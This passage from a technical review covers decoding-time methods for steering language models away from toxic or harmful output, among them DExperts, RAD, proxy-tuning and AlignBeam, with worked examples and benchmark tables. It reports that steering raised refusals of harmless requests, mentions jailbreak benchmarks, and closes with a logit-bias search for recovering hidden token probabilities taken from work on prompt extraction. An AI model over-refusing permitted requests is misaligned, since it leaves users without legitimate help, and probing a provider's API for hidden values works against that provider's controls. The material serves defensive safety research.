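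**Expert and anti-expert models.** DExperts uses two separate small models, one fine-tuned on wanted text and the other on unwanted text. It skips the class probability and multiplies each token's ordinary probability by a ratio:

new p(x) ∝ p(x) × (p₊(x) / p₋(x))^α

Here p₊ and p₋ are the next-token probabilities of the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the steering strength. In logits, the program computes z + α(z₊ − z₋).

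DExperts is close to Bayes' rule. If the two models described their classes perfectly, p₊(x) / p₋(x) would be the factor by which x changes the odds that the text is wanted. DExperts therefore weights candidates by odds, where Bayes' rule uses probabilities. Suppose one token leaves a 90 percent chance of civil text and another leaves a 99 percent chance. The second probability is only 1.1 times the first, but the odds are 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, an elevenfold difference. As a result, DExperts still clearly favors the safer of two fairly safe candidates, while plain Bayesian weighting barely distinguishes them.

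Deng and Raffel introduced reward-augmented decoding (RAD) in 2023. A small reward model scores each shortlisted continuation, and the program adds β times the score to that token's logit. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 50, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring token's probability to the other's by e⁵, or about 148. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it can reuse its computation for the text so far and process only the new token for each candidate.

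Self-debiasing (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) relies on the model's own response to a description of toxic text, so it needs no second model. At each step, the program queries the model twice, once with the ordinary text and once with a sentence in front of it saying that hateful or disrespectful language follows. If the added sentence raises a token's probability by d, the program multiplies the token's ordinary probability by exp(−λd), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a token that rises from 0.2 to 0.5, with λ = 10, the factor is e⁻³, or about 0.05.

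**Word statistics.** The simplest recent method doesn't run an extra model at all. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, count how often each token occurs in text with the attribute and in text without it. Their method, SWAI, scores a token by

(log odds in wanted text − log odds in other text) / standard error

The division keeps rare tokens from getting extreme scores by chance. If a token is ten times as common in one collection as in another of equal size, counts of 1,000 and 100 give a score of about 22, while counts of 10 and 1 give only about 2.2. At each step, SWAI takes the steered model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores, which makes each about 4.5 times as likely relative to the rest.

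| Method | What it reads from the steered model | What the developer supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPLM | Hidden states and gradients, so no hosted API will do | A small classifier or a word list |
| FUDGE | Probabilities of a shortlist | A classifier trained on partial text |
| GeDi | Probabilities of a shortlist or the whole vocabulary | A small two-mode model with the same vocabulary |
| DExperts | Probabilities of a shortlist or the whole vocabulary | Two small models with the same vocabulary |
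| RAD | Probabilities of a shortlist | A reward model |
| Self-debiasing | Two sets of probabilities, one for each prompt | A sentence describing the unwanted text |
| SWAI | Probabilities of the top 100 tokens | Labelled text and the steered model's tokenizer |

GeDi and DExperts need the matching vocabulary because they combine scores token by token. A classifier or reward model can score candidates as ordinary text, so in principle it can use its own tokenizer. Krause and colleagues' published code could steer GPT-3 through OpenAI's API because GPT-3 splits text into the same tokens as GPT-2.

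Because SWAI's scores never change during an answer, a developer could roughly imitate it with a fixed logit bias in a single call, without reading any probabilities or continuing a partial answer. But the bias would also raise the probability of favoured words where they don't fit, which SWAI avoids by choosing only among likely candidates.

### One step of DExperts

Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The word "her" is usually harmless, but here it leads towards an assault. Suppose the steered model has three candidate next tokens, with the invented probabilities below, and the strength α is 2.

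| | "his" | "a" | "her" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steered model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Anti-expert | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expert ÷ anti-expert | 1.67 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Ratio squared | 2.78 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Steered model × squared ratio | 1.389 | 1.2 | 0.008 |
| New probability | 0.535 | 0.462 | 0.003 |

The last row shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 2.597. The probability of drawing "her" falls from one in five to about one in 325. "A" gains more probability than "his", although the expert gives "his" the higher probability, because the ratio between the two small models' probabilities is larger for "a".

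A real vocabulary has tens of thousands more tokens, and this calculation can make very unlikely ones much too probable. Suppose a fourth token has a probability of 0.00001 in the steered model, 0.001 in the expert and 0.00001 in the anti-expert. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 100. Multiplying its square, 10,000, by the steered model's probability gives 0.1. After rescaling, the program would draw this token almost 4 percent of the time, although the steered model alone would draw it once in 100,000 times. Estimates of such small probabilities are unreliable, so the ratio between them may be pure noise.

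DExperts applies the ratio only to tokens in the steered model's nucleus, so the ratio can't bring back tokens from the tail. SWAI uses only its top 100 tokens for the same purpose. Cutting the list first also suits APIs that return only a short list, as long as that list contains a safe option.

### What DExperts achieved in 2021

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with an expert and an anti-expert that they had fine-tuned on online comments. About 160,000 of the comments had been marked as toxic by at least half of their human annotators, and 1.4 million had been marked as toxic by none. They ran 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with the steering strength set to 2.

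| Method on GPT-2 Large | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.41 |

Steering cut toxicity probability by three-quarters and raised perplexity by about a quarter. If every prompt carried the same risk, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from about 2.9 percent to 0.5 percent. The steered text was about as varied as the unsteered text.

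The non-toxic expert reduced toxicity only a little when it generated the text alone. It had learned from online comments, and avoiding the worst of them doesn't teach a model to write carefully. Most of the reduction comes from the contrast between the two small models. Steering without an expert still produced less toxic text than GeDi, but made the text considerably less fluent.

Human raters saw a smaller benefit. On 120 prompts, they called the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's more often than the reverse, by a margin of 10 percent, and found the two equally fluent. The human and automatic results differ partly because toxicity probability is based on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the raters compared randomly chosen ones, most of which weren't toxic in the first place.

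DExperts also needed little data. Fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text took about three minutes on one graphics card and was enough to bring toxicity down to about GeDi's level. A developer could therefore train an anti-expert for the kind of abuse a particular product attracts.

The most relevant test for hosted models used GPT-3 Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model in OpenAI's API at the time. Using the top 100 logprobs, DExperts lowered the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same drop as on GPT-2. Liu and colleagues reported no perplexity for GPT-3, so the effect on fluency is unknown. The method can't be used on the strongest hosted models now, because they return no logprobs.

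DExperts and GeDi are both much faster than PPLM. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, a continuation of up to 20 tokens took 0.09 seconds without steering, 0.19 to 0.33 seconds with DExperts (depending on the size of the small models), 0.28 seconds with GeDi and 25.4 seconds with PPLM. Zhang and Wan (2023), in *MIL-Decoding*, found a much bigger slowdown for DExperts and GeDi. Their times were 0.012 seconds without steering, 0.41 with GeDi, 0.48 with DExperts and 5.8 with PPLM. Differences in software probably explain much of the gap between the two sets of figures. Neither set includes the network delay of calling a hosted model once per token, which would often take longer than everything else combined.

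### Results on newer open models

DExperts does less well in later comparisons. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on four open models with prompts from ToxiGen, a set of openly and subtly hateful statements about social groups. They again sampled 25 continuations per prompt, and they measured toxicity with Detoxify, a free classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias compared several methods on their 1,199 provoking prompts, again at temperature 0.1. The toxicity column below gives the toxicity probability before and after steering.

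| Test | Steered model | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | DExperts | 0.54 → 0.48 | 17.5 → 18.1 |
| Shao and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | DExperts | 0.59 → 0.45 | 7.5 → 10.6 |
| Shao and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | DExperts | 0.79 → 0.60 | 16.7 → 26.7 |
| Shao and colleagues | Falcon-7B | DExperts | 0.59 → 0.29 | 10.7 → 28.2 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | GPT-2 Large | DExperts | 0.639 → 0.562 | 4.1 → 4.2 |
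| Saglam and Kalogerias | GPT-2 Large | GeDi | 0.639 → 0.250 | 4.1 → 7.5 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | GPT-2 Large | RAD, β = 50 | 0.639 → 0.120 | 4.1 → 5.5 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | Llama 3.1-8B | RAD, β = 50 | 0.617 → 0.141 | 3.5 → 4.5 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | Gemma 2-2B | RAD, β = 50 | 0.588 → 0.121 | 3.4 → 4.3 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | Qwen3-4B | RAD, β = 50 | 0.295 → 0.088 | 4.3 → 5.2 |

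In Shao and colleagues' tests, DExperts reduced toxicity on every model but halved it only on Falcon-7B, where perplexity rose from 10.7 to 28.2. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by two to three points on LLaMA2-7B and Falcon-7B and rose slightly on OPT-6.7B. ToxiGen is also a harder test than non-toxic web sentences, because a hateful prompt makes a hateful continuation more likely.

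The weak DExperts result at temperature 0.1 may come from applying the temperature before the correction. Suppose a risky token has a probability of 0.5 and a harmless one 0.3, and the correction multiplies the odds of the harmless token over the risky one by 100. If the program applies the correction first, the harmless token is nearly always chosen. If it applies the temperature first, the risky token becomes (0.5 / 0.3)¹⁰, or about 165, times as likely as the harmless one, and is still chosen 62 percent of the time after the correction. Saglam and Kalogerias don't explain the DExperts figure, but they blame this kind of sharply peaked distribution for the failure of SASA, a related method that reads hidden states.

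RAD was the most consistent of the methods that work on output probabilities, and its β lets the developer trade fluency for safety. On Llama 3.1-8B, raising β from 50 to 100 lowered the toxicity probability from 0.141 to 0.069 but raised perplexity from 4.5 to 6.1. At β = 300, the toxicity probability was 0.022 and perplexity was 17, nearly five times that of the unsteered model.

RAD did worse when Saglam and Kalogerias raised the temperature to 1 and took 25 continuations per prompt instead of three. With β = 100, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.991 to 0.226 on GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.637 to 0.492 on Qwen3-4B. More samples give every method more chances to fail, but that doesn't explain why RAD helped so much less on Qwen3-4B, the newer model.

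An and colleagues found that SWAI's clearest advantage over GeDi and DExperts on Llama 3.1-8B was in controlling reading level. SWAI produced text at the requested level 85 percent of the time, according to GPT-4o, against 35 to 39 percent for the other two methods and plain prompting. Accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points when the researchers shuffled the scores among the tokens, so the steering depended on the word statistics.

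The evidence on toxicity is much weaker. The test measured how well a method produced both toxic and non-toxic text on request, and SWAI produced toxic text only 38 percent of the time when asked. Its overall accuracy was 78 percent, against 77 for DExperts. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, don't settle which method is better, because SWAI's 0.552 matches a calculation for one class, while the scores for GeDi and DExperts look like averages over both. Without a figure for unsteered text, the test can't show how much toxicity SWAI removes.

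A customer of a hosted model also needs to know whether small models can steer a much larger one. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested many pairings of an anti-expert with a steered model, using no expert and adjusting probabilities instead of logits. Steering usually worked best when the anti-expert was a lightly modified copy of the steered model. On GPT-2 XL, such a copy lowered the toxicity probability from 0.432 to 0.124, while an anti-expert built on the smallest GPT-2 lowered it only to 0.230.

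Customers can't copy a hosted model, so the mismatched pairs are the ones that matter to them. In one encouraging result, anti-experts with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters both lowered the toxicity probability of Llama 2 70B from 0.276 to 0.157, although the smaller one reduced fluency more. When Shao and colleagues tried a different task, rewriting toxic sentences, a toxic model with half a billion parameters made almost no difference to a steered model with 7 billion.

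Most of these experiments steered base models, which have had no safety training and therefore produce enough toxic text to measure. Even base models rarely produce it without a provocative prompt. On BOLD, a set of 23,679 milder prompts, Saglam and Kalogerias found that unsteered Llama 3.1-8B had a toxicity probability of 0.3 percent at low temperature. A hosted chat model has had safety training, so the drops in the tables overstate how much a developer would reduce toxicity by steering one.

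### Forecasting the whole sentence

All these methods choose one token at a time, but what makes a text toxic is often a whole sentence. Bayes' rule shows what a score must do to bridge the gap. For a text of n tokens, multiply the steered probabilities from each step:

Πₜ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) × p(a | x₁ … xₜ) / p(a | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Each attribute probability appears once on top and once, a step later, underneath. All of them cancel except the first and the last, which leaves

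p(text) × p(a | text) / p(a)

This is exactly the distribution a developer would get by sampling many complete texts and keeping only those with the attribute. If the attribute probability is forecast perfectly, choosing tokens one by one produces the same distribution without an extra strength setting. Any shortfall comes from errors in that forecast.

The attribute probability has to predict whether the finished text will be non-toxic. Suppose the model would go on to write abuse 40 percent of the time after one candidate token and 5 percent of the time after another, though neither token is offensive. A classifier that scores only the text so far gives both the same score and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A good forecast gives them 0.6 and 0.95, the probabilities that the finished text will be free of abuse.

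SWAI can't forecast in this sense because its scores ignore context. Its list of the 50 tokens most typical of toxic text includes many obscenities, but also "her", "she", "women", "black" and "you". When SWAI steers away from toxicity, it usually doesn't give these words the bonus that it gives tokens such as "government", "million" and "company". This makes insults less likely, but also ordinary sentences about women.

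GeDi and DExperts use context, since their small models read the whole text before scoring the next token. If "her" often follows a phrase like "he grabbed" in toxic comments, the anti-expert can learn that pattern. Both methods' forecasts are limited by how closely the comments they learned from match the text the steered model is writing. FUDGE deals with the problem most directly, by training on unfinished text labeled with its eventual outcome.

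Zhang and Wan tested how much context matters with a network trained on whole comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The labels didn't mark individual tokens, so the network had to learn which ones were responsible. Words like "stupid" and "rubbish" can be harmless or insulting depending on context, so the network scores each candidate token together with the preceding text. On GPT-2 Medium, their method lowered the toxicity probability from 0.35 to 0.07, while DExperts lowered it to 0.14 with similar fluency.

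Their network scores each candidate token from the preceding text, without explicitly predicting what will follow, yet it did better than DExperts. One reason may be that a few offensive words account for most toxic comments, as the researchers observed in their training data. Another may be that the standard test stops after 20 tokens, which leaves little room for a sentence to become toxic after a harmless start. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about foresight over a paragraph or a long answer.

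Questions are a harder case, because one harmless word can commit the model to a harmful position. Zhang and Wan give the example "Are people with mental illness crazy?", where answering "yes" would do the damage. In their test of 40 questions on sensitive topics such as abuse, inequality and terrorism, DExperts raised the toxicity probability from 0.40 to 0.45, while their own method lowered it to 0.18. The DExperts increase is only two questions out of 40, so it is better read as no improvement than as harm. DExperts still did worse here than on the web prompts, where it cut toxicity by more than half.

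Liu and colleagues' experiments on sentiment show that steering succeeds less often when the prompt already leads away from the wanted sentiment. They collected prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, and steered towards positive text with experts trained on film reviews. DExperts made 36 percent of the continuations positive, compared with 94 percent on neutral prompts, where GPT-2 alone was positive half the time. With only a negative anti-expert, 4 percent of continuations of the negative prompts were positive, so for such prompts a developer needs a model of the wanted text as well as a model of what to avoid.

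## Can a small open model pass its safety training to a large hosted one?

DExperts requires a developer to train two small models, one on wanted text and one on unwanted text. Proxy-tuning (Liu et al., 2024) applies the same formula to a pair that often already exists, a small model before and after its makers trained it to act as an assistant. In 2023, for example, Meta released Llama 2 both as a base model and as a chat model that follows instructions and refuses many harmful requests. If the smallest Llama 2 pair could steer a much larger model, a developer could give the larger model the effect of Meta's safety training without training anything.

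### Adding the effect of training

At each step, the program computes

z_new = z_large + (z_tuned − z_untuned)

where z_large is the steered model's list of logits, and z_tuned and z_untuned come from the small model after and before training. Suppose a user asks for help with a crime. The answer could open with "Sure", with "First", or with "I", as in "I cannot help with that". The logits below are invented.

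| | "Sure" | "First" | "I" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steered model | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Small model, tuned | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Small model, untuned | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Tuned − untuned | −3 | −2 | +4 |
| New logit | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Old probability | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| New probability | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.965 |

Training the large model directly would also shift its logits. Proxy-tuning matches the directly trained model exactly if that shift equals the small model's shift for every token in every context, apart from a constant added to all the logits. In practice, the two shifts only need to be close enough to favour the same tokens.

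That is plausible for habits that a model of any size can learn, such as declining politely. It should fail where the right response depends on something the small model can't do. If a request hides its purpose in a cipher or in specialised chemistry, the small model may not recognise the danger even after safety training. Its trained and untrained versions will then give similar scores, so the difference between them won't make the large model more likely to refuse. The assumption should also fail for skills that improve with model size, and for a large model that has already had similar training, because the program then applies the effect of that training twice.

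The formula can also be written as z_tuned + (z_large − z_untuned), which describes a small chat model improved by whatever a larger model learned from more text. Proxy-tuning is therefore useful only if it outperforms the small chat model alone, since the developer could otherwise use that model.

### The same formula as a reward

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, reached the formula by another route, which they call emulated fine-tuning. They treat fine-tuning as a search for a model whose answers earn a high reward without drifting far from the untuned model. For an answer y with reward r(y), the best solution is

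p_tuned(y) ∝ p_untuned(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where β sets the penalty for drifting. Solving for the reward shows that r(y) / β is log(p_tuned(y) / p_untuned(y)), plus a constant. Any before-and-after pair therefore defines a reward, even if nobody used one in training. Emulated fine-tuning applies the small pair's reward to the large model:

p_new(y) ∝ p_large(y) × p_tuned(y) / p_untuned(y)

For complete answers, this gives exactly the model that ideal training of the large one on that reward would produce. But no program can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so the method applies the ratio one token at a time. This brings back the forecasting problem, because the small pair's ratio for a token reflects how the *small* model would probably continue. Suppose the small base model usually follows "First" with harmless rambling, while the large one follows it with working instructions.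 Training then gave the small model little reason to avoid "First", so the ratio pushes the large model away from it too weakly.

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They combined small and large models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Steering a large base model with a small pair closed nearly 70 percent of the gap in factual accuracy between small and large fine-tuned models. Helpfulness, meaning the chance that a critical user would be satisfied, depended more on the size of the fine-tuned pair. Some effects of fine-tuning therefore change with model size, which counts against the simplest version of the assumption.

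Their most relevant experiment for safety trained one copy of Llama 2 7B purely for helpfulness and another purely for harmlessness. The program then mixed the two rewards:

r = λ × r_help + (1 − λ) × r_safe

Changing λ from 0 to 1 moved the answers smoothly from cautious to compliant without retraining, so a developer could choose a different balance for a children's tutor than for a tool used by security researchers. Applying the mixed reward to the 70B base model gave a better trade-off than applying it to the 7B one.

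### What happened with Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used the 7B pair to steer the 13B and 70B Llama 2 base models, and compared the results with Meta's own chat versions. To test toxicity, they had the models continue ToxiGen prompts, each a list of several hateful statements about one of 14 groups, and used a classifier to label the continuations as toxic or not. The table gives percentages for the 70B model.

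| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxiGen, toxic outputs (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, wins against an older OpenAI model | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, school maths problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

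On average, proxy-tuning closed 88 percent of the gap between the 70B base model and its chat version, but results varied widely across benchmarks. By the figures in the table, it closed all of the gap on ToxiGen, 53 percent on GSM and 121 percent on the open questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

The ToxiGen result is strong evidence that a small model's tendency to refuse can carry over to a model ten times its size. But the task is easy for any model with safety training, as the 7B chat model's perfect score shows. The prompts are openly hateful, and none is written to disguise its purpose.

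The weak GSM result fits the expectation that skills which improve with model size transfer badly. Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning changed the left-hand sides of equations in the worked solutions, where the model sets up a calculation, more than twice as much as the results on the right. Evidently the small pair helped the larger model lay out its working more than it helped with the mathematics itself.

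On TruthfulQA, 92.3 percent of the proxy-tuned 70B model's open-ended answers were true, compared with 85.8 percent of the chat version's, and the proxy-tuned model's answers were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct training overwrites some of a model's knowledge, while proxy-tuning does not change its weights.

A steered large model can do no better than the small tuned model alone, as happened on the programming benchmark DS-1000. With a 7B model specialised in Python as the tuned half of the pair, the steered 70B model solved 50.6 percent of the problems. The 7B model solved 53.6 percent by itself.

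Steering changed the base model's first choice for about a quarter of the tokens on ToxiGen and 13.5 percent on GSM, most often near the start of an answer. Some of the promoted tokens had been extremely unlikely before steering. For example, models steered by a pair trained on GSM almost always put four hash signs before the final answer, a convention that only the small tuned model had learned.

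### The test on a closed model

Because of the API limits described earlier, Liu and colleagues could test GPT-3.5 only on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. They used 3,531 questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023, after GPT-3.5's reported training cutoff of September 2021. They retrieved ten articles for each question and trained Llama 2 7B further on all of them, which raised its accuracy from 28.4 to 37.2 percent. Adding the resulting change in Llama's scores for A, B, C and D to GPT-3.5's scores raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent.

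The gain is statistically significant, but it concerns recent knowledge, not safety. The set-up was also favourable, because the researchers chose the articles to match the test questions. Each answer was a single letter, so the experiment did not test whether a small pair can steer a closed model through a whole refusal.

### Training the proxy with the large model in view

In ordinary proxy-tuning, the small model learns without any information about the model it will steer. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, changed this with a method they call Consistent Proxy Tuning. During training, they add the frozen large model's logits to the small model's and subtract those of an untuned copy. They then measure the error of

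z_small + α(z_large − z_untuned)

against the correct answer, and adjust only the small model. It therefore learns whatever correction the combination still needs. If the large model already gets an example right, there is little left to learn from it.

The drawback is that training requires calling the large model for its logits on every example. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of those calls with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from the values at similar inputs and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Their program gets the large model's logits for a small, varied set of training examples and fits the Gaussian process to them. Training then uses the Gaussian process's predictions instead of the large model's logits, except on the examples where those predictions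 are most uncertain. The program used 1.38 percent of the calls that Consistent Proxy Tuning needs.

Both teams steered Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 7B on classification and question-answering tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The two columns aren't comparable, because the tasks and the type of fine-tuning differ.

| | He and colleagues, 6 tasks | Xie and colleagues, 11 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
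| 13B, untuned | 54.89 | 55.92 |
| 7B, fine-tuned, working alone | 70.62 | 85.33 |
| 13B with ordinary proxy-tuning | 70.58 | 84.92 |
| 13B with Consistent Proxy Tuning | 72.99 | 86.41 |
| 13B with the Gaussian-process method | — | 86.85 |
| 13B, fine-tuned directly | 76.49 | 88.58 |

Most of the rise that Xie and colleagues stress, from 55.92 to 86.85 percent, comes from the small model having learned the tasks. That model reached 85.33 percent alone, so the large one added about 1.5 points. Ordinary proxy-tuning did slightly worse than the small model alone in both studies. On one set of science questions, He and colleagues found that it lowered the 13B model's accuracy from 53.85 to 50.17 percent, while their own method raised it to 55.85.

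Xie and colleagues also tested a closed model, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, which returned five logprobs. The task was to answer "yes" or "no" to whether one sentence follows from another. Training the Gaussian process took 31 calls, and accuracy on 275 examples rose from 90.91 to 93.45 percent, or seven more correct answers. The tuned 14B proxy alone scored 92.36 percent, only three fewer correct answers than the combination. The method saves calls only during training, since every new question still needs the hosted model's logprobs.

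Neither team measured safety. Their methods might suit a safety decision with a one-word answer, such as whether a request breaks a developer's rules, but the small fine-tuned model might make that decision almost as well without the hosted one.

### What is left to add when the large model already refuses?

The large Llama 2 models in these experiments were base models. A hosted chat model already refuses most openly harmful requests, so its remaining failures are mostly disguised requests and jailbreaks.

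With the invented logits above, a second dose of safety training would multiply the odds of "I" over "Sure" by e⁷, or about 1,100. If a jailbreak had cut a hosted model's chance of refusing to 5 percent, this could restore it to about 98 percent. But if the jailbreak also works on the small chat model, the odds may not change at all. The small model can also mistake a harmless question for a dangerous one, and then a hosted model that would have refused once in 1,000 tries would refuse about half the time.

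*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) is the closest experimental test. Its method uses a 3-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to steer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It averages the two models' probabilities for the first few tokens, usually six, and then the larger model continues alone. It generates three answers this way and returns the one that a small judge model rates safest. Unlike proxy-tuning, it does not subtract the predictions of an untuned small model, and it works when the two models have different vocabularies.

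Steering had a large effect on models with little safety training. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, refused 17.5 percent of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark without steering and 94.4 percent with it. Most of the gain came from the first three steered tokens. Steering also carried over the chat model's excessive caution, and the refusal rate for harmless requests that look dangerous rose from 11.0 to 22.3 percent.

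The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that an automatic judge counted as safe, for two models that already refused many requests.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B-Base | With proxy-tuning | With AlignBeam | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | With AlignBeam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 95.6 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| HarmBench, standard | 80.8 | 83.2 | 89.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
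| HarmBench, contextual | 64.5 | 69.4 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| Sorry-Bench | 55.2 | 68.2 | 79.8 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 27.6 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has had full safety training, are the better guide to how steering would affect a hosted model. Steering changed its scores very little on four of the benchmarks. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts wrap harmful requests in longer stories, steering made it ten points less safe. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the mixing disrupted the larger model's handling of context. The small chat model may also have accepted disguised requests that the larger one would have refused.

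Proxy-tuning helped Qwen3-8B-Base less than AlignBeam did on all five benchmarks. Chawla and colleagues say this is because proxy-tuning subtracts a fixed unsafe direction, but the difference between the small models isn't fixed, since it is recomputed in every context. Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9 percent of AdvBench requests without steering, although it is nominally a base model. If the small untuned Qwen model also refuses often, subtracting its scores removes much of the caution that the developer wanted to pass on, which may better explain the result.

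### Can a weaker model correct a stronger one?

A small model can sometimes pass its safety training to a larger one, even if it is less accurate overall, provided that its training gave it something the larger model lacks. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, this was recent news. The updated Llama 2 7B answered only 37.2 percent of the news questions correctly, yet it improved GPT-3.5, which had answered 54.2 percent. An 8B proxy with 87.64 percent accuracy raised Qwen-Plus from 90.91 to 92.36 percent, although that is only four more correct answers.

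General safety training meets that condition less easily, because the hosted model has usually had more of it, and the small model is likely to miss the most carefully disguised requests. The size of the gap probably matters too. When Chawla and colleagues steered a 7B base model with a 0.5B chat model, its score on the standard HarmBench test reached 80.2 percent, and with a 7B chat model it reached 98.2 percent. They attribute the difference more to the quality of each chat model's safety training than to its size, though in practice larger models often come with better safety training.

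A better use may be to add rules that the provider never trained into its model. A school might want a tutor that explains essays but won't write them, or a bank might want an assistant that never recommends particular shares. A developer could train a small model on examples of such a rule, and the before-and-after difference would then add something the large model hadn't been trained on. The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment by Mitchell and colleagues suggests that the developer could adjust the rule's strength later. But they used base models, and none of these five teams tested a custom rule on a closed model.

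## What breaks when the API returns only a few probabilities or refuses partial answers?

Most of the steering results so far come from open models that researchers ran themselves, so their programs could read a score for every token and have the model continue any half-written answer. A hosted model may allow neither, in which case the same formulas give wrong results, cost far too much or don't run at all.

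### When the safe token isn't on the list

Most steering methods multiply each candidate token's probability by a factor and rescale the products so they add up to 1. In the invented example below, the hosted model's two most likely tokens are bad, and the only good one ranks third.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability in the hosted model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
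| Steering factor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Steered probability, three tokens listed | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Steered probability, two tokens listed | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The program draws the good token about 82 percent of the time when the API lists all three tokens, but never when it lists only the two bad ones. In that case the penalty has no effect, because it multiplies both bad tokens' probabilities by the same factor, which rescaling cancels. The bad tokens therefore keep the two-to-one ratio they had before steering.

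Truncation does much less harm when the short list contains a good option. If the second token's factor were 4 instead of 0.1, the first token would get 3.6 percent with the full list and 4.8 percent with the short one.

In general, the share of the steered probability that truncation throws away is

lost share = m × w_out / (m × w_out + (1 − m) × w_in)

where m is the probability of all the unlisted tokens together, and w_out and w_in are the average factors of the unlisted and listed tokens, weighted by probability. The program can work out m by subtracting the listed probabilities from 1. It can't work out w_out, because it doesn't know how m divides among the missing tokens. Even a tiny m can matter. If the list covers 99.9 percent of the probability but the unlisted tokens' average factor is 1,100 times higher, they should receive 52 percent.

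Short lists of token probabilities suit some tasks better than others. When a model continues an ordinary web sentence, the top 100 tokens nearly always include harmless words, and DExperts is designed to ignore tokens outside the nucleus anyway. A jailbroken chat model is a harder case because its most likely first tokens may all begin a harmful answer.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives some idea of how much a typical API hides. The study tracks a model's scores for words associated with refusing and with complying. In a simulated API that listed the top 20 tokens, only 2 to 3 percent of the refusal tokens remained visible. The problem is smaller for steering, which needs only one suitable opening word at the right moment, but a program can't count on finding that word. In the proxy-tuning test on GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues excluded 1.8 percent of the multiple-choice questions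 because none of the four answer letters was in the top five tokens.

A developer can partly guard against this failure by checking the average factor of the listed tokens before rescaling. In the table's example the average is 0.1, a clear warning that none of the listed tokens is good. The program can then abandon the answer and show a fixed refusal. If the API accepts partial answers, the program can also write the first words of a refusal itself, although it won't have the hosted model's probabilities for those words.

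### Searching for a hidden probability

A caller can use logit bias to estimate the probability of a token that the API doesn't list. The caller sets the temperature to zero, so that the model always writes its top token, and then finds the smallest bias that makes it write the target token instead. Morris and colleagues describe this search in their work on recovering hidden prompts.

The search is a bisection, which means that each call halves the range of possible answers. Suppose the target's logit is 7.3 below the top token's, and the caller knows only that the gap is under 16. A bias of 8 makes the target appear. Biases of 4, 6 and 7 don't, and 7.5 does. Five calls have placed the gap between 7 and 7.5. Once the range is narrow enough,

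logprob(target) = logprob(top token) − smallest winning bias

Nazir and colleagues point out that this requires only logit bias, greedy decoding and the top token's logprob. A program that steers among a few measured tokens doesn't need the logprob, because the gaps between those tokens' logits determine their relative probabilities.

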